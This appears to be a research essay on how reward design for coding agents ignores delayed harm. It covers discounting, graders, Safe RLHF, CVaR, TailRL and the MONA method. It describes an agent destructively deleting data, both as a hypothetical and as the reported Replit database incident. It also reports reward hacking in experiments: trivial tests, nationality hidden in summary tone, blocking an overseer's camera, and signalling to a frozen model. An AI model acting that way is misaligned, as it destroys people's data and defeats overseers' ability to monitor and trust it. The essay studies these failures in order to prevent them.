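### Damage that the score leaves out

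Coding agents train in long episodes. *SWE-Universe* (2026) allows up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows 200 turns and 256,000 tokens. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) limits episodes to 60 turns in training, to save computing costs, and 150 in evaluation. According to *SWE-TRACE* (2026), such agents most often receive a single reward at the end, based on whether the submitted code passes its tests.

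With γ = 1 and one score at the end of the episode, delayed consequences within the episode are not discounted. An action on turn 3 that makes the tests fail on turn 180 lowers the return as much as the same mistake on turn 179. Learning which action caused the failure is harder because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, the final reward does not identify the turns that mattered.

Some algorithms also weaken the training signal from long failures by dividing each run's contribution by its length. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, which documents a project that trains web-browsing agents, reports that failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. Dividing by length therefore made the signal per token about 2.4 times weaker in failed runs than in successful ones, and the agent's runs gradually became longer. The project now divides by a constant instead.

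Harm that appears after scoring has no weight in the agent's return, like any other loss after the last step. Suppose a coding agent has to pass a set of tests, but the disk is full. It can delete a folder of old customer records and finish in 5 turns, or compress the records and finish in 15. It passes in 95% of runs if it deletes the records and in 93% if it compresses them, because compressing them sometimes makes it run out of turns. There is a 20% chance that somebody needs the records a month later, and if they have been deleted, the loss would be 100 times the value of the task.

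Deleting the records has an expected loss of 20 times the value of the task, but the score does not include that loss. Training therefore favours deletion, which has a value of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for not deleting. Changing γ does not correct this, and at γ = 0.95 per turn the preference for deletion is even stronger, with values of 0.77 and 0.45.

It does help if the grader, the program or person that scores the run, checks for the damage. If the grader detects the missing folder with probability q and then fails the run, deletion is worth 0.95 × (1−q) without discounting, and compressing is better once q is above about 2%. At γ = 0.95, q has to be above 41%, because deleting the records also saves ten turns, so discounting makes an imperfect check much less effective.

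Some graders cannot detect such damage. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the agent submits its changes to the source code, and the grader applies them to a fresh copy of the environment before running the tests. This gives every submission the same starting point, but the fresh copy still contains anything the agent deleted outside those changes. Such a deletion does no real harm in a sandbox, but the agent gets no training signal against doing the same thing on a real machine.

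A grader could instead compare the environment before and after the run. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes training in which the score depends on the final state, which leaves room for such a comparison. Designers would still have to say which changes matter, since in SafeLife a penalty for every change led agents to do nothing or to undo changes they had not caused. Another option is to score individual steps. *SWE-TRACE* trains a model to do this from a written list of criteria, and a criterion against deleting data without a copy would penalise the agent on the turn when it happens. (*SWE-TRACE* uses step scores to show which decisions help to solve the task, not to prevent damage.)

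### A deleted database

Agents have taken destructive actions outside training. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions to make no changes. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The data was recoverable.

The incident shows what an agent can do with access to a live database, but it is not evidence for any particular cause in training. A short horizon, a reward that ignored side effects or a misunderstanding could each have produced the same action. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with different discounts, episode lengths or graders and count their destructive actions. Replit began to separate the databases that agents use in development from live ones, which helps protect live data whatever the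 cause.

### Constraints and tail objectives for language models

Designers can also change how training treats bad outcomes. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while using a Lagrangian constraint to hold average harm under a limit. One model scores how helpful each response is, and another scores how harmful it is. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. But the harm score covers only the text of a single response, so it would not count damage that an agent's command causes a month later.

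DeepSeek used a safety reward instead of a limit. It trained a model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, then used that model's scores as the reward. Each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and its responses received only the matching score, so responses to ordinary requests received no safety score. In the final stage, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

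Risk-averse objectives add little when the score is only pass or fail. If the agent passes with probability q, its expected score is q, and its CVaR at level α is 1 − (1−q)/α, or 0 if that is negative. Neither falls as q rises, so a risk-averse agent has no reason to prefer a policy with a lower pass rate. In the disk example, CVaR at 10% is 0.5 for deletion and 0.3 for compression, so a risk-averse agent would also delete the records. CVaR can help only if the score has at least a third level for disasters, below ordinary failure.

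Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give extra weight to the other end of the distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises

∫₀¹ log P(score > τ) dτ.

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. A small increase in a 1% probability of exceeding some threshold τ adds about 100 times as much as the same increase in a probability close to 1. They prove that this objective equals the infinite sum

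(B₁ − 1)/1 + (B₂ − 1)/2 + (B₃ − 1)/3 + …,

where Bₖ is the expected best score among k attempts. With N attempts per task, training optimises the first N terms.

Suppose a careful agent always scores 0.9. A reckless agent scores 1 in 80% of runs, but destroys data and scores 0 in the other 20%. Higher values are better in every row.

| Objective | Careful agent | Reckless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.9 | 0.8 |
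| CVaR at 10% | 0.9 | 0 |
| TailRL, first 16 terms | −0.34 | −0.22 |

TailRL favours the reckless agent even though the score fully reflects the disaster. This makes sense if somebody can run many attempts and keep only the best. In a maze task, TailRL learned from starting policies that succeeded in only 0.01% of attempts, while methods that maximise the expected score failed. In a program-optimisation task, the best of 1,024 TailRL attempts achieved a 7.7-fold speed-up, whereas two standard methods ended up copying the original program.

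Unlike a slow program, which can be thrown away, an agent's worst attempt on real data cannot be undone. In 16 runs, the reckless agent has a 97% chance of destroying data at least once. Tail objectives of this kind are therefore suited to producing candidates in a sandbox, not to training an agent that will act directly on live systems.

### The argument for short horizons

A short horizon also has an advantage, because an agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no incentive to carry out a long plan to obtain them, including one its designers would oppose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops this idea to address reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action that looks harmless enables a later one to earn reward. Human overseers may not recognise such a plan and so may not penalise it.

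Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), has two parts. The agent maximises only the reward for its present step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. To stop it from being useless at longer tasks, an overseer adds an approval reward for how useful the action seems for the future:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval.

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer when the agent takes it. The overseer's approval must not depend on what the step actually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the present step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

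Experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two used versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step tasks.

- **Writing tests.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.
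- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.
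- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push in both. An agent with a horizon of one step did not.

Both methods received the same rewards in the first two settings, so the difference in their results came from the horizon. This comparison is much more direct evidence than a single incident during deployment, although it concerns misleading scores rather than destroyed data.

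It also makes the usual training of coding agents look like a poor combination of incentives. With γ = 1 over 200 turns, an agent has an incentive to set up a later reward many turns in advance, including by planning around the grader, as in the test-writing task. But because the score is given at the end of the episode, the agent has no incentive to avoid harm that appears afterwards, such as the loss of someone's data.

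Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, and it would probably not find good strategies that people do not understand. Their example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the test-writing task, the model could still write a program that returns the expected answer to each test. In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, because they considered the risks small enough to handle by monitoring. They intended it mainly for later systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

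### Can an overseer's foresight replace the agent's?

An agent with no incentive to control later states also has no incentive to protect them, so under MONA only the approval reward can make the agent avoid delayed harm.

In principle an overseer can make up for an agent's short horizon, much as a mentor can. In the delayed-disaster example, a far-sighted overseer would value the precaution at 100, its undiscounted benefit, and the agent would receive that approval at once. Even with γ = 0, the agent would give up 1 unit to earn it. The overseer's estimate of the risk can also be inaccurate, since the agent takes the precaution as long as the overseer puts the chance of disaster above 0.01%, a hundredth of the true figure. The disaster can come after a long delay, or even after the episode ends, because the overseer can still take it into account.

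The recurring hazard is harder to judge. With 50,000 steps left and a gain of 0.1 per step, the overseer should reject the fast mode if the hazard is above two in a million. Ruling out a hazard of that size with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million steps without a failure. An overseer with less data has to rely on an understanding of the machine, since MONA cannot make up for missing knowledge of the danger.

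The experiments provide little evidence about how good that foresight has to be. In the camera task, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, then added noise. With noisier approval, the agent needed a horizon of more than one step to perform well, though even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. This is encouraging, but random noise around the right answer is a mild test, because an overseer who has never thought of a certain disaster makes the same mistake every time, and averaging over many steps does not correct it.

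Letting an overseer see the results of an agent's actions could improve its foresight, but it can also bring back reward hacking. This happened in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of a second, frozen model's decision instead of a prediction. The first model learned to convey nationality to the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. This is a problem for delayed harm, because people often discover an unexpected danger only through its consequences. Overseers could perhaps study past accidents and apply the lessons to new actions, but the more closely approval follows results, the more incentive the agent has to manipulate them.

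A compromise is to count rewards over the next M steps and then add approval for the state reached. Rewards after those M steps have no direct weight, whereas discounting only reduces their weight gradually. A longer horizon lets the agent itself learn from more of the consequences, but in the camera task it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

For the agent with the full disk, a good overseer would have to see the delete command before scoring the step and know that the folder held the only copy of the records. MONA would remove any incentive for the agent to disguise the folder as temporary files a few turns before deleting it, but the overseer would still have to learn from another source that somebody will need the records next month.
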